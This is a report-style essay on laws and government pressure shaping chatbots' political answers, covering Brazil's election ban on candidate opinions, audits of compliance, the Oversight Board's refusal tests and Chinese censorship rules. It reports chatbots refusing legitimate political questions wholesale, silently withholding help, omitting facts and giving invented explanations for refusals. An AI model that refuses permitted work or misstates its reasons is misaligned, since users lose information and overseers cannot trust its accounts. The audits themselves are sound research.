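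If a user asks whose budget plan would raise the deficit more, the accurate answer is Moura's, by about 50 billion reais. That answer hurts Moura with voters who worry about debt. A lenient judge might accept it because it ranks plans rather than candidates, but a strict one could call it indirect disfavouring. It would be more cautious to give the two estimates separately and let the user compare them, though Moura's lawyers could object to that too. Both estimates may also rest on doubtful assumptions. A good answer would explain which is less certain, but under this rule, explaining one estimate's weaknesses is legally riskier than leaving them out.

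**"Did this candidate lie about the election?"** A careful chatbot would answer that Moura's claim is false, and that whether he lied depends on whether he knew it was false. That answer is an assessment that disfavours Moura. The chatbot may explain that the voting machines are reliable, since that is not about a candidate, but it takes a legal risk if it adds that Moura claimed otherwise. This is a real question in Brazil, where the TSE itself barred Jair Bolsonaro from office for spreading false information about the electoral system, and where his son Flávio was a leading candidate for president in 2026. A chatbot could perhaps safely repeat a court's finding, but most false claims by candidates never reach a court.

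The ban therefore works best on the first question, which a chatbot has no special authority to answer. On the other two, it protects whichever candidate has the worse plan or made the false claim. It does so regardless of party, but the rule would be very useful to an official who wanted to shield one candidate.

### Early tests

A few weeks after the court adopted the rule, AFP tested it by asking ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini for the "best candidates for the 2026 elections". All three ranked politicians. ChatGPT's "honest conclusion" was that two right-wing politicians were technically the best options. They were Tarcísio de Freitas, the governor of São Paulo, who had ruled out running, and Romeu Zema, a former governor of Minas Gerais. Lula came between second and fifth on the lists, and Flávio Bolsonaro came last or did not appear. OpenAI told AFP that ChatGPT is "trained not to favour candidates".

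The most detailed evidence comes from the Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade (ITS Rio), a research institute in Rio. For its *Boca de IA* (2026), researchers put the same questions to seven chatbots in March, before the rule, and again in May. They used a new free account for each service and a new conversation for each question. Eleven questions were about candidates, such as who would be the best president for the economy or the best governor of Bahia. In July they repeated the test and extended it to the governors' races in all 26 states and the federal district. The table shows the percentage of answers in which they found a ranking, with the July figures taken from Terra's *Quem é o melhor candidato?* (2026).

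| Chatbot | March | May | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 0 | 100 | 97 |
| ChatGPT | 82 | 91 | 94 |
| Gemini | 91 | 91 | 82 |
| Perplexity | 100 | 91 | 76 |
| Grok | 100 | 82 | 100 |
| Claude | 17 | 55 | 100 |
| DeepSeek | 73 | 36 | 85 |
| Average | 66 | 78 | 90 |

The rise in the averages probably does not mean that the ban made things worse. Meta AI accounts for the whole rise between March and May. It had refused all election questions in March, and Meta replaced the underlying model in April. Without Meta AI, the average fell slightly, from 77% to 74%. The July test added many more questions about governors, and the chatbots ranked candidates more often on those questions (93%) than on questions about the presidency (81%), as Lourenço (2026) reported in *IAs violam regra eleitoral em 90% das respostas analisadas*. The samples are also small. The presidential percentages in July are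 consistent with only six questions per chatbot, so one answer could change a chatbot's score by 17 points.

### What counts as a ranking

The scores depend heavily on how ranking is defined. With no settled case law, ITS Rio treated ranking by any criterion as forbidden. An answer counted as a ranking if it listed candidates in order, named a favourite, gave one candidate more prominence, or mentioned only a few without explaining why.

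Some of the answers covered by the ban were poor. When asked for the best candidate for governor of São Paulo, Perplexity replied that Freitas was the strongest name and cited his 82.5% chance of winning on Polymarket, a foreign betting site. Brazil had banned such election contracts a month earlier. The user had asked who would govern best but got the betting favourite, and a voter could easily confuse the two.

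Other answers seem harmless. In July, Claude told a user that it would not say whom to vote for, then offered a neutral overview of the main candidates, beginning with Lula. The researchers counted this as a ranking because the overview put the candidates in an order, but any list does that. *IAs não dizem em quem votar, mas quase sempre citam Lula primeiro* (Caparroz, 2026) reports a survey by the Fundação Getulio Vargas, a Brazilian university, published two days before the first round. The chatbots avoided recommending anyone, but Lula came before Flávio Bolsonaro in 98.7% of the answers that mentioned both. Caparroz adds that this does not indicate political preference. Lula was the incumbent and led many polls. Alphabetical order would have put Bolsonaro first every time, and his opponents could have called that favouritism too.

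Officials disagreed about how the chatbots were behaving. The federal prosecution service, the MPF (2026), receives the institute's reports under a cooperation agreement and contacts AI companies that break the rule. Yet on 2 September, less than a month after the 90% figure came out, the TSE's disinformation unit told prosecutors that AI tools had shown "extremely responsible behavior" when asked to recommend candidates. The Brazilian Report's *Chatbots refuse to pick a candidate for Brazilian voters* (2026) contrasted this with a new study of eight chatbots that was much less favourable. Some of the disagreement may reflect real improvement, since the institute ran its July test before the companies had to file their plans. But if officials mean different things by "recommend", a company cannot know whether its chatbot complies.

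### The campaign and the vote

Other studies also found violations. Bahia Notícias' *Chatbots de IA ignoram normas do TSE e tentam influenciar eleitores* reported in June that the main chatbots were still breaking the rule. In August the campaign group Eko found factual errors, suggestions of candidates, and answers personalised to the user. The newspaper Correio Braziliense ran its own test and found that the companies' chatbots behaved differently (Lopes, 2026, *Chatbots erram sobre eleições e chegam a sugerir candidatos, diz estudo*). A larger study in September, of 18,360 answers from 1,679 conversations, again found chatbots suggesting candidates (Panho, 2026, *Ferramentas de IA sugerem candidatos e podem influenciar decisão do eleitor*).

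The research group InternetLab found that chatbots had reinforced distrust of Brazil's electoral system, as Mori (2026) reported in *Plataformas de IA generativa têm reforçado desconfiança no sistema eleitoral, diz estudo*. The ban on opinions about candidates does little about this, because a chatbot can cast doubt on the voting machines without mentioning any candidate. A false belief that the count is rigged may do more damage than an overview of the candidates that begins with Lula.

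Jornal de Brasília's *Procuradoria investiga atuação de big techs e pede informações ao TSE* (2026) reports that prosecutors opened an investigation into technology companies' conduct and asked the TSE about its meetings with AI platforms. *Como a Justiça Eleitoral está aplicando as novas regras de IA?* (Archegas, 2026) reviewed how electoral courts were applying the year's AI rules at the end of September, and reported novel interpretations and practical difficulties. No fine against an AI company for a chatbot's opinion seems to have become public, before or since the first round on 4 October. The rule's main effect so far has therefore come through the companies' own precautions.

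### Refusals

The studies provide much less evidence on the opposite failure, in which a chatbot declines a legitimate question. Most counted recommendations and errors, and none described here reports how often a chatbot refused to compare two budget plans or check a candidate's claim.

Two chatbots showed some signs of the risk. Meta AI got a perfect score in March because it blocked every election question, including who the candidates were. The rule had not yet taken effect, so it did not cause the blocking, but a company that wanted a perfect score could do the same. DeepSeek gave half as many rankings in May as in March, partly because it declined to discuss who would govern best and sent users to official sites. Over the same period, the share of its answers that cited the press or opinion polls fell from 100% to 42%. Its users therefore also got less information, though with so few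 questions this may be due to chance.

Chatbots can comply without refusing to answer. When asked for the best candidate in Pernambuco, DeepSeek suggested comparing proposals, administrative records and alliances. ChatGPT gave similar advice in July when asked whom to vote for as president, and for the first time since March it listed no names. These replies suit an undecided voter but would not help someone who asked which plan costs more.

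The TSE does not object to all chatbots and runs its own, ChatVote. The tool answers questions about polling places, registration and the election calendar, and the TSE offered it to regional courts in October, according to Senado Notícias' *TSE oferece assistente virtual aos tribunais regionais para orientar eleitores* (2026). An official chatbot is a sensible source for such facts but would be a poor one for judging whether the government kept its promises.

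### Dutch and Canadian alternatives

The Dutch data protection authority tested four chatbots before the parliamentary election of October 2025. It gave them the views of invented voters and compared their advice with that of established online voting guides, which match a user's answers to the parties' stated positions. The chatbots ranked either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first in 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in over 80%. Several smaller parties almost never came first, even when the invented voter's views matched theirs exactly. The authority advised people not to use chatbots to decide how to vote.

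An official cannot easily bend this test's standard. If a voter agrees with one party on every issue, a voting adviser should name that party, whether or not the official likes it. The test also measures something that harms voters, whereas the order of names in a list may not harm them. A company can respond to the test by improving its chatbot, but in Brazil even a chatbot that matched voters to parties perfectly would be illegal.

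People may ignore a warning. The Star quotes Theo Araujo, a communication researcher who found that one in ten people in the Netherlands were likely to ask chatbots about candidates during that election. Dutch voters also have good voting guides to use instead, which makes it easier to tell them to avoid chatbots.

Hause Lin, who led the *Nature* experiments on chatbots and voters, has proposed dealing with chatbots under Canada's election law, which already contains narrower rules than Brazil's ban. It requires large online platforms to keep a public register of political advertisements. It also forbids knowingly false statements about certain facts, such as a candidate's criminal record or citizenship, made during an election period to affect the result. Applied to chatbots, such rules would still allow the accurate answer about the deficit. They would also miss most chatbot errors, because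 there is no clear intent to affect an election when a model invents a criminal record. They would work better against a company that told its chatbot to spread the lie.

### Is a short ban a fair price?

Supporters of the ban can argue that voters lose little because it lasts only a few months. Experiments show that conversations with chatbots can sway voters, and a court cannot easily undo the effect on an election after discovering that a company steered its chatbot. Hidden steering is hard to detect, whereas a ban on recommendations is simple to state and applies to every candidate. Newspapers, friends and campaigns can still say whom they support. Araujo also told AFP that voters are likely to see chatbots as neutral sources and examine their answers less critically, which is a reason to treat a chatbot's endorsement differently from a columnist's.

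The reply is that chatbots' silence helps candidates voters already know. An incumbent is in the news every day. Brazil also divides most of the free campaign airtime by parties' seats in the lower house, so a new party gets very little. Its candidate may have the best plan for a voter's main concern, and a chatbot that could compare all the plans might be the voter's only realistic way to find out.

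The Brazilian evidence weakens this reply somewhat. When chatbots ranked candidates freely, they rarely mentioned minor presidential candidates such as Samara Martins and Rui Costa Pimenta. They mostly repeated the polls, so an outsider gained little from them. But the researchers asked who was best, a question that invites a list of front-runners. A question about a specific policy gives a lesser-known candidate a better chance of being mentioned, and the ban discourages chatbots from answering that too.

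The argument about price is strongest for a ban on telling people how to vote, and much weaker for a ban on "disfavouring" anyone. The TSE could have adopted only the first ban, and it could have set an end date. The same resolution bans new AI-made images and recordings of candidates from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, but the clause on opinions has no dates. Judges might well confine that clause to election periods, since it belongs to the rules on election advertising. Until they do, a chatbot that accurately criticises the governing party's economic record in 2027 could give that party grounds to complain.

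## Government pressure and refusals to criticise governments

A company that fears such complaints can have its chatbot stop discussing the governing party without any official asking for it. If a rule is vague and the penalty is large, refusing may be less risky for the company than answering, and a court will have no order to review. Several leading models are less likely to criticise repressive governments than free ones, though nobody has shown that government pressure is the reason.

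### An illustration: what an answer costs

Suppose a company earns 2 million euros a year from answering questions about the government's record. A new law forbids "politically manipulative" answers without defining them, and allows a fine of 35 million euros. The company's lawyers estimate a 10% chance of a fine each year.

| Choice | Income | Average cost of fines | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 2 million | 10% × 35 million = 3.5 million | Loss of 1.5 million |
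| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The company refuses the whole class of questions, including those it could answer accurately. It would rather refuse only the risky ones, but its lawyers can't tell which those are. It would start answering again if a clearer definition brought the chance of a fine below about 5.7%, or if the maximum fine fell below 20 million.

The table leaves out the loss to users, who may have valued the answers at far more than 2 million. It also includes no cost to the company from refusing. If refusals drove away other business worth 3 million a year, the company would do better to answer and risk the fine. Competition can therefore protect accurate answers, though less so when every rival faces the same law.

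The outcome is worse if the governing party controls the agency. Suppose half the income comes from questions about that party and half from questions about the opposition, and the lawyers expect a 9% chance of a fine for answers about the governing party and 1% for answers about the opposition. Each set of answers would bring in 1 million, but fines would cost an average of 3.15 million for the governing party's set and 350,000 for the opposition's. The company keeps only the answers about the opposition, so the chatbot now criticises only the opposition, even though the law names no party and the agency has fined nobody.

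What legal scholars call collateral censorship arises when a law punishes a company for what it lets through but not for what it blocks. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI developers, who may find it easier to refuse broadly than to copy a government's finer distinctions.

### The Oversight Board's test

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) directly tested whether models protect governments from criticism, using 10 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Board is a body of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions about posts. Meta funds the Board through a trust but had no role in the research.

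The researchers chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). They picked four targets in each place: a high office, a named leader, a governing institution and the government as a whole. For each target, they asked each model for a protest flyer, a satirical limerick, three yes-or-no opinions, and two pieces of writing that justified or satirised violence. They made every request five times and collected 13,524 answers.

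The researchers sent the requests in English from Australia, which was not one of the ten places, so none of the restrictive laws applied to the user. They also switched off the cloud providers' extra safety filters and told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly. The results therefore describe the underlying models, and a consumer chatbot with its own filters and system prompt may behave differently.

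On average, the ten models refused 14% of requests for critical flyers and poems about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The table shows eight of the ten models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places (%) | Refusals, restrictive places (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 30 |
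| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 59 |
| Average of all ten | 14 | 34 |

The overall gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because the study covers only ten places. After allowing for differences between models, places and targets, the researchers estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places, with a plausible range of about 3 to 27.

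Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. It wrote none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand, and its replies sometimes stated that it never wrote such material about any political leader. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy. The Board warns that models' explanations of their own refusals are unreliable, so these replies may mislead users without revealing why the models refused. Whatever the reason, people planning a lawful protest in Brisbane against the Chinese government would get less help than people protesting against the British government.

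Refusal rates do not exactly match how strictly each place's laws limit speech. Taiwan protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate, and Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% of requests about it, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. Turkey enforces its law against insulting the president, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer the researchers requested against President Erdoğan. Some models may be reacting to subjects that seem delicate, such as anything involving China, more than to what a country's law forbids.

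### Opinions about governments

The models refused 41% of requests for opinions about both groups of governments, and more than 90% of requests involving violence. When they gave opinions, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. But they were more likely to deny there were good reasons to protest against the restrictive ones. They rated the two groups' performance in office about equally.

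The models' written reasoning suggests that many of their answers about protest were about safety, although they look like sympathy for repressive governments. The reasoning mentioned risk in 57% of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive places, compared with 12% of the 145 that advised against it in permissive places. Advising against protest on safety grounds is sensible for someone in Riyadh, but it is a poor answer to a question about whether protesters have good reasons, because a protest can be both dangerous and justified.

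A few models also had an outsized influence on these averages, because models that often refused contributed few opinions. DeepSeek-V3.2 favoured the Chinese authorities in all 60 of its answers about them. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 84% of cases, but favoured the Turkish authorities in only 2%.

### What could explain the gap

The Board says that it "cannot determine the cause" of the link between restrictive laws and refusals. It suggests that the models may have absorbed bias from their training text, that post-training may have had side effects, or that companies may have restricted some answers on purpose. Suzor, one of the Board members who led the research, adds in *An Export We Don't Want* that many of the effects could come from companies' failure to check their models.

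The differences between models from the same company are some evidence against a secret order. If Thailand had persuaded Google to protect its king, one would expect both Gemini models to refuse to criticise him, but Gemini 3 Flash didn't refuse any requests for flyers or poems. Its results, and those of Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5.2, also show that a developer can avoid the gap, though not that these developers tried to.

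Training text is a plausible cause that requires no contact between a government and a company. For *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. Tang (2026) reported in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that it replied in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots, though they expect governments to try.

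*Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) compares the Board's data with the FTC's proposal on hidden steering, whose examples are nearly all hypothetical. The Board has better evidence that a problem exists. But the FTC's theory requires deliberate steering by a company, and the Board did not find any, so even a well-drafted rule against hidden steering might not cover these refusals.

### Refusals and omissions in other audits

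Counting refusals misses chatbots that answer but leave out awkward facts. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) measured both refusals and omissions in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*. They call a refusal, an error message or a stock reply *hard censorship*, and the omission of important facts *soft censorship*. They use both terms even where nobody intended to censor.

One study analysed 156,486 answers from 14 models that were asked "Tell me about" each of 2,371 political figures, in whichever of the six official United Nations languages each model supported. The models refused only 3.3% of the time, but the refusals followed a pattern. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and had very high refusal rates in Russian. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more often for Chinese figures than for others. Gemini, with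 its normal safety filters on, refused most often for people from the United States and other rich countries.

The researchers counted an omission when a model left out a kind of praise or accusation, such as an accusation of war crimes, that at least 80% of the models had included. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused questions about Chinese figures but often left things out of its answers, so it would have scored well in an audit that counted only refusals.

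The measure has a serious weakness for legal use because most of the models are Western, so a Russian or Chinese model may appear to omit something when it really disagrees. In one comparison, the models agreed on at least one accusation or piece of praise for only 9 of the 57 Chinese figures, too few to support firm conclusions. Models that give short answers also tend to score badly. Noels and colleagues oppose strict regulation of AI and would rather have a variety of models and more openness about how companies moderate them.

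Some refusals have nothing to do with politics. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) tests whether a refusal is political by removing the political content from the request. If the model then answers, the paper treats the original refusal as a sign of political censorship, because the request was not harmful in itself.

In a better-controlled comparison in September 2026, Liu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests when the activity was in China, 24% when it was in a foreign democracy and 29% when the places were fictional. One of the models, Kimi, gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city, but directed users to official channels when the city was Chinese.

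The Chinese models also refused requests to mobilise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the requests supported the government (54% compared with 24%). This resembles the Chinese state's censorship of social media, which earlier research found was aimed more at collective action than at criticism.

But the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised a government without organising anyone. Three of the four could distinguish these requests from mobilising ones, correctly labelling the criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time when the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of fulfilling them. The illustration about fines would predict these refusals, since a cautious company would block harmless requests along with dangerous ones. Safety training that generalised too broadly could also explain them, and the study can't separate the two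 explanations.

Fear of fines is a weaker explanation for the American models' refusals in the study. These models refused 23% of the requests about China and almost none about other places. But China has blocked ChatGPT since 2023, so its regulators have little power over the company that makes it.

When answering political requests, the Chinese models avoided the task without openly refusing it 2% of the time in English and 23% of the time in Chinese. An inspector who tested the models only in English, or who counted only open refusals, would underestimate how often they withheld help.

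### China's content rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), known in English as the Interim Measures on generative AI, took effect in August 2023. Article 4 requires companies to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image. In the Chinese text, the same item also covers false and harmful information. A true statement can therefore still break the rule if it harms the nation's image.

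The rules work mainly through approval in advance. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. The regulator also checks services after launch. In a campaign between April and July 2025, it reported that companies had improved their blocking of "politically sensitive and pornographic content".

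In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five others on 145 questions about Chinese politics. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the non-Chinese models refused more than 3%. Some answers were worse than refusals because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons.

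Two details suggest that regulation contributed to the refusals. The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so Chinese models are not simply worse at answering. ChatGLM refused least of the four and was the only one whose tested version was released before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove causation, and a single early model is weak evidence.

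In 2026 China added rules, effective July 15, for chatbots that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional contact, such as AI companions. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules exclude customer service, work assistants and question-answering tools that involve no such contact. They would usually not cover an ordinary chatbot's answer about a tax, though the 2023 rules still would.

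These rules put manipulation and political content in the same list. According to the full translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the first item of Article 8 bans content that endangers national security or honour, spreads rumours or violates core socialist values. The sixth bans using psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that damage their lawful rights and interests.

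The ban on manipulation is fairly narrow because it requires both a bad decision and damage to the user. Suppose a companion chatbot correctly tells a lonely user that the government's budget cuts closed the local clinic. An official would struggle to call that manipulation, but could call it an attack on the nation's honour under the first item. A manipulation clause is not authoritarian just because it appears in an authoritarian law, but even a careful definition of manipulation does little to protect an answer when the law also contains a broader ban.

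Fines under the 2026 rules are small, from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan in serious cases and up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) if a violation has harmed someone's life or health. The authorities can also order a company to stop the service, which is a much greater threat to a firm with millions of users.

### India and Turkey react to particular answers

In February 2024 an Indian user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied, accurately, that some experts had called his policies fascist, and it listed their reasons. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a junior technology minister, wrote on X that the answer violated India's internet rules and parts of its criminal law.

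On March 1, weeks before a general election, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory telling online platforms to ensure that their AI systems did not allow bias or discrimination or threaten the electoral process. The ministry also told them to get government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable models to the public, and to report back within 15 days. After the technology industry objected, the ministry replaced the advisory on March 15, dropping the permission requirement but keeping the language about bias and elections.

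The advisory was not a statute and its legal force was doubtful, but a company with a large business in India still had good reason to follow it. On March 12, Google announced that Gemini would restrict answers to election questions in India. Google had already announced similar limits in December 2023 as part of its preparations for the 2024 US election. The minister's complaint may have prompted the extension to India, or Google may have planned it anyway.

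The Missouri attorney general's letters about the ranking of presidents were similar pressure, and FIRE, a free-speech organisation, notes that no lawsuit followed.

On July 9, 2025, a court in Ankara, Turkey, ordered a block on some of Grok's posts on X, and prosecutors opened an investigation. Grok had replied to Turkish users with vulgar insults about President Erdoğan and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison. Grok itself stayed available, though a minister said a complete ban was possible.

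Few people would defend those posts as political assessment, but Turkish prosecutors have used the same offence against people who merely criticised Erdoğan, so a company can't assume that a polite and accurate answer is safe. The effect of pressure is also hard to trace in this case. xAI withdrew Grok's instruction about politically incorrect claims in the same days, but the scandal over Grok's antisemitic messages would be enough to explain that. Eight months later, Grok 4 Fast refused none of the Oversight Board's requests for flyers and poems, including those about Turkey, though the Board did not test what users inside Turkey would receive.

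### What the US government buys

The US government has used its purchasing to put pressure on AI companies. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires a model to be nonpartisan and bars its developer from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

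The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma. Under the order, a vendor that loses its contract for breaking the principles may have to pay for shutting down its system. In December 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, directing agencies to write the principles into their contracts. The memorandum mostly requires documentation, such as a vendor's rules on acceptable use, a summary of how it trained the model, and a way for government employees to report biased answers. Vendors do not have to hand over the model itself.

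The best argument for the order is that the government, like any customer, may choose what to buy. A tax office that uses a chatbot to summarise letters has good reason to want a politically neutral one, just as it may require its staff to keep politics out of their work. A company that dislikes the terms can decline the contract and sell to everyone else. The order also says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. Its exception for judgements that users can see resembles a disclosure rule, which is easier to apply fairly than a ban on opinions.

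A developer may not find it worthwhile to keep one version of a model for the government and another for everyone else. Suppose a federal contract is worth $50 million. Training and maintaining a separate government model would cost $60 million, while changing the existing model would cost $5 million, so the company changes the model for everybody. A student who asks about racial discrimination then gets an answer written to satisfy a federal buyer, without knowing that the buyer influenced it. The Oversight Board notes that developers' choices in a foundation model also carry over into other firms' products, such as a bank's customer-service tool.

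The strength of this reply depends on what the contract covers. If an agency asks only for a different system prompt, the company can supply one cheaply and leave the public chatbot alone. If the agency evaluates how the model was trained, the public version is likely to change too. A narrower order could have applied the principles only to the product delivered to the government and excluded the vendor's other products from consideration.

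The order's choice of DEI as its example of "ideological dogma" adds to the concern. The term has no settled meaning, and an agency that wants to please the White House will look for DEI first. As with the FTC's draft, a later administration could choose a different example, and an honest vendor would then face new terms for the same answers. Since an agency can usually find some other reason not to renew a contract, the vendor might never learn that the decision was political.

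### Making pressure visible

The Oversight Board recommends that AI companies publish the requests governments make about their models' answers, at every stage from training to public use, and explain how they responded. They should also have a published policy for demands that conflict with international human-rights law. When law, company policy or government pressure has shaped an answer or refusal, the user should get a notice that names the country and the restriction. Businesses that build on a model should get similar information.

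Social media companies disclose more about government requests than AI companies do. Meta reports government requests to restrict posts, and since 2024 has told users when such a request led to a removal. According to Asare-Kyei's *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI publish how many requests they get for users' data, but there is almost no public information about requests to change what a model produces. OpenAI also publishes a policy on requests to remove or restrict content, under which it may inform the user.

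Governments are no more forthcoming. Asare-Kyei, a member of the Oversight Board, says the Board sent freedom-of-information requests to 16 agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK. It asked whether they had contacted AI companies to obtain conversations or to have models include or leave out particular facts or opinions. Fifteen replied, but none provided the information. Many, including the Indian technology ministry, which had issued the 2024 advisory, said they had no such information or no relevant policy. India's Election Commission refused on grounds that included commercial confidence, and London's Metropolitan Police would neither confirm nor deny holding most of what the Board requested.

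These replies don't prove that the agencies are hiding anything, since some may never have contacted an AI company. But if only companies have to publish the requests they receive from governments, a government can forbid them to do so. A duty on agencies to publish the requests they make would be harder to evade, at least where courts enforce such duties.

If companies published the government requests they receive, the public would learn about an Indian minister's complaint or a Turkish court order. This would not expose refusals like those in the illustration about fines, where the company acted on its lawyers' advice and no official contacted it. To disclose those, a company would have to publish the classes of political question it has told its chatbot to refuse, and its reasons.

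A company can attach an accurate notice when a filter it wrote to comply with a particular law blocks an answer, but not when the model has learned from its training text to avoid criticising a king. If the model explained the refusal itself, users might get another invented policy about world leaders. The company can still run tests like those of Liu and colleagues, changing only the country in a request, and publish any differences it finds, even if it can't explain them.

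## Which rules free-speech law allows

A company under pressure to change its chatbot's political answers can ask a court for protection. In the United States it would rely on the First Amendment, which bars the government from "abridging the freedom of speech". Most other democracies have joined human-rights treaties that protect expression but let governments restrict it for certain reasons. Under either kind of law, a government could probably punish a company for knowingly telling voters the wrong polling day, but it would have much more trouble punishing accurate criticism of a governor.

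### Whose speech a chatbot's answer might be

The First Amendment may protect a chatbot's answers because of the rights of the developer, the user who instructs the chatbot, or the person who reads the answers. Hardly anyone argues that the chatbot has constitutional rights of its own.

The developer's claim to First Amendment protection rests on the choices it makes. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) lists selecting training data, setting the aims of post-training and limiting what a model may write. Barthold added at a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel (2026) that how strongly a chatbot disagrees with its users is also an expressive decision. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for political answers support this argument because they resemble a newspaper's instructions to its reporters.

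Users also express themselves through chatbots. The digital-rights group EFF argues that a chatbot's output reflects the user's instructions. If a woman asks a chatbot for a letter opposing a new railway, the letter expresses her opinion, and a law banning the letter would restrict her speech.

Readers have a right to receive information even from a source that has no rights. Barthold gives the example of Aristotle, whom Americans have a right to read even though he is long dead. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held "communist political propaganda" from abroad until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court did so because the law burdened the addressees, and it did not decide whether the foreign publishers had any rights. A law that stopped chatbots from criticising the governor would burden readers similarly.

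Opponents reply that speech requires someone who means something by it. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* cites a 2021 article by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, which describes language models as stitching words together by probability, without reference to meaning. This is a fair objection to the developer's claim, since nobody at the company chose the words and perhaps nobody there will ever read them. It is less convincing against the reader's claim, because a voter who reads a correct comparison of two budgets learns the same thing whether or not its author meant anything.

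On the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel, Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a middle position. She said that some of what developers do to build a chatbot is expressive but much of it is not, and that the hard part is telling them apart.

The developer's claim is, oddly, stronger for a company that secretly trains its chatbot to oppose the railway than for one whose chatbot reached the same conclusion from the evidence. The first company can argue that the answers express its views, whereas nobody at the second company chose the conclusion. The reader's right covers both answers, but it doesn't help the first company keep its training secret, because disclosure gives readers more information.

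### The Garcia case and later rulings

The first court to consider the question left it open. In 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the developer, Character Technologies, and Google. The companies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's speech.

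Garcia's lawyers argued that AI output is not speech unless it reflects a human's intent to communicate, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. They relied partly on a 1983 case in which an appeals court refused to recognise the free-speech rights of Blackie, a talking cat.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that the company could invoke its users' rights. But she found that the defendants had compared chatbots with video games and social media without explaining what made them alike, or why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage, and most of the lawsuit went ahead.

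The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, replies that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the judge should have asked who was speaking. He suggests that the companies emphasised their users' rights because calling themselves publishers could make them liable for defamation. FIRE, in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), called the judge's analysis cursory and urged early review by a higher court, but she declined to refer the question to one. Lyons (2026) notes in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that the parties then settled, leaving the question without a definitive answer.

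No later decision seems to have settled it. In October 2026, OpenAI was raising a First Amendment defence in a suit by a widow who says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the attack that killed her husband at Florida State University (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). A judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of people, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

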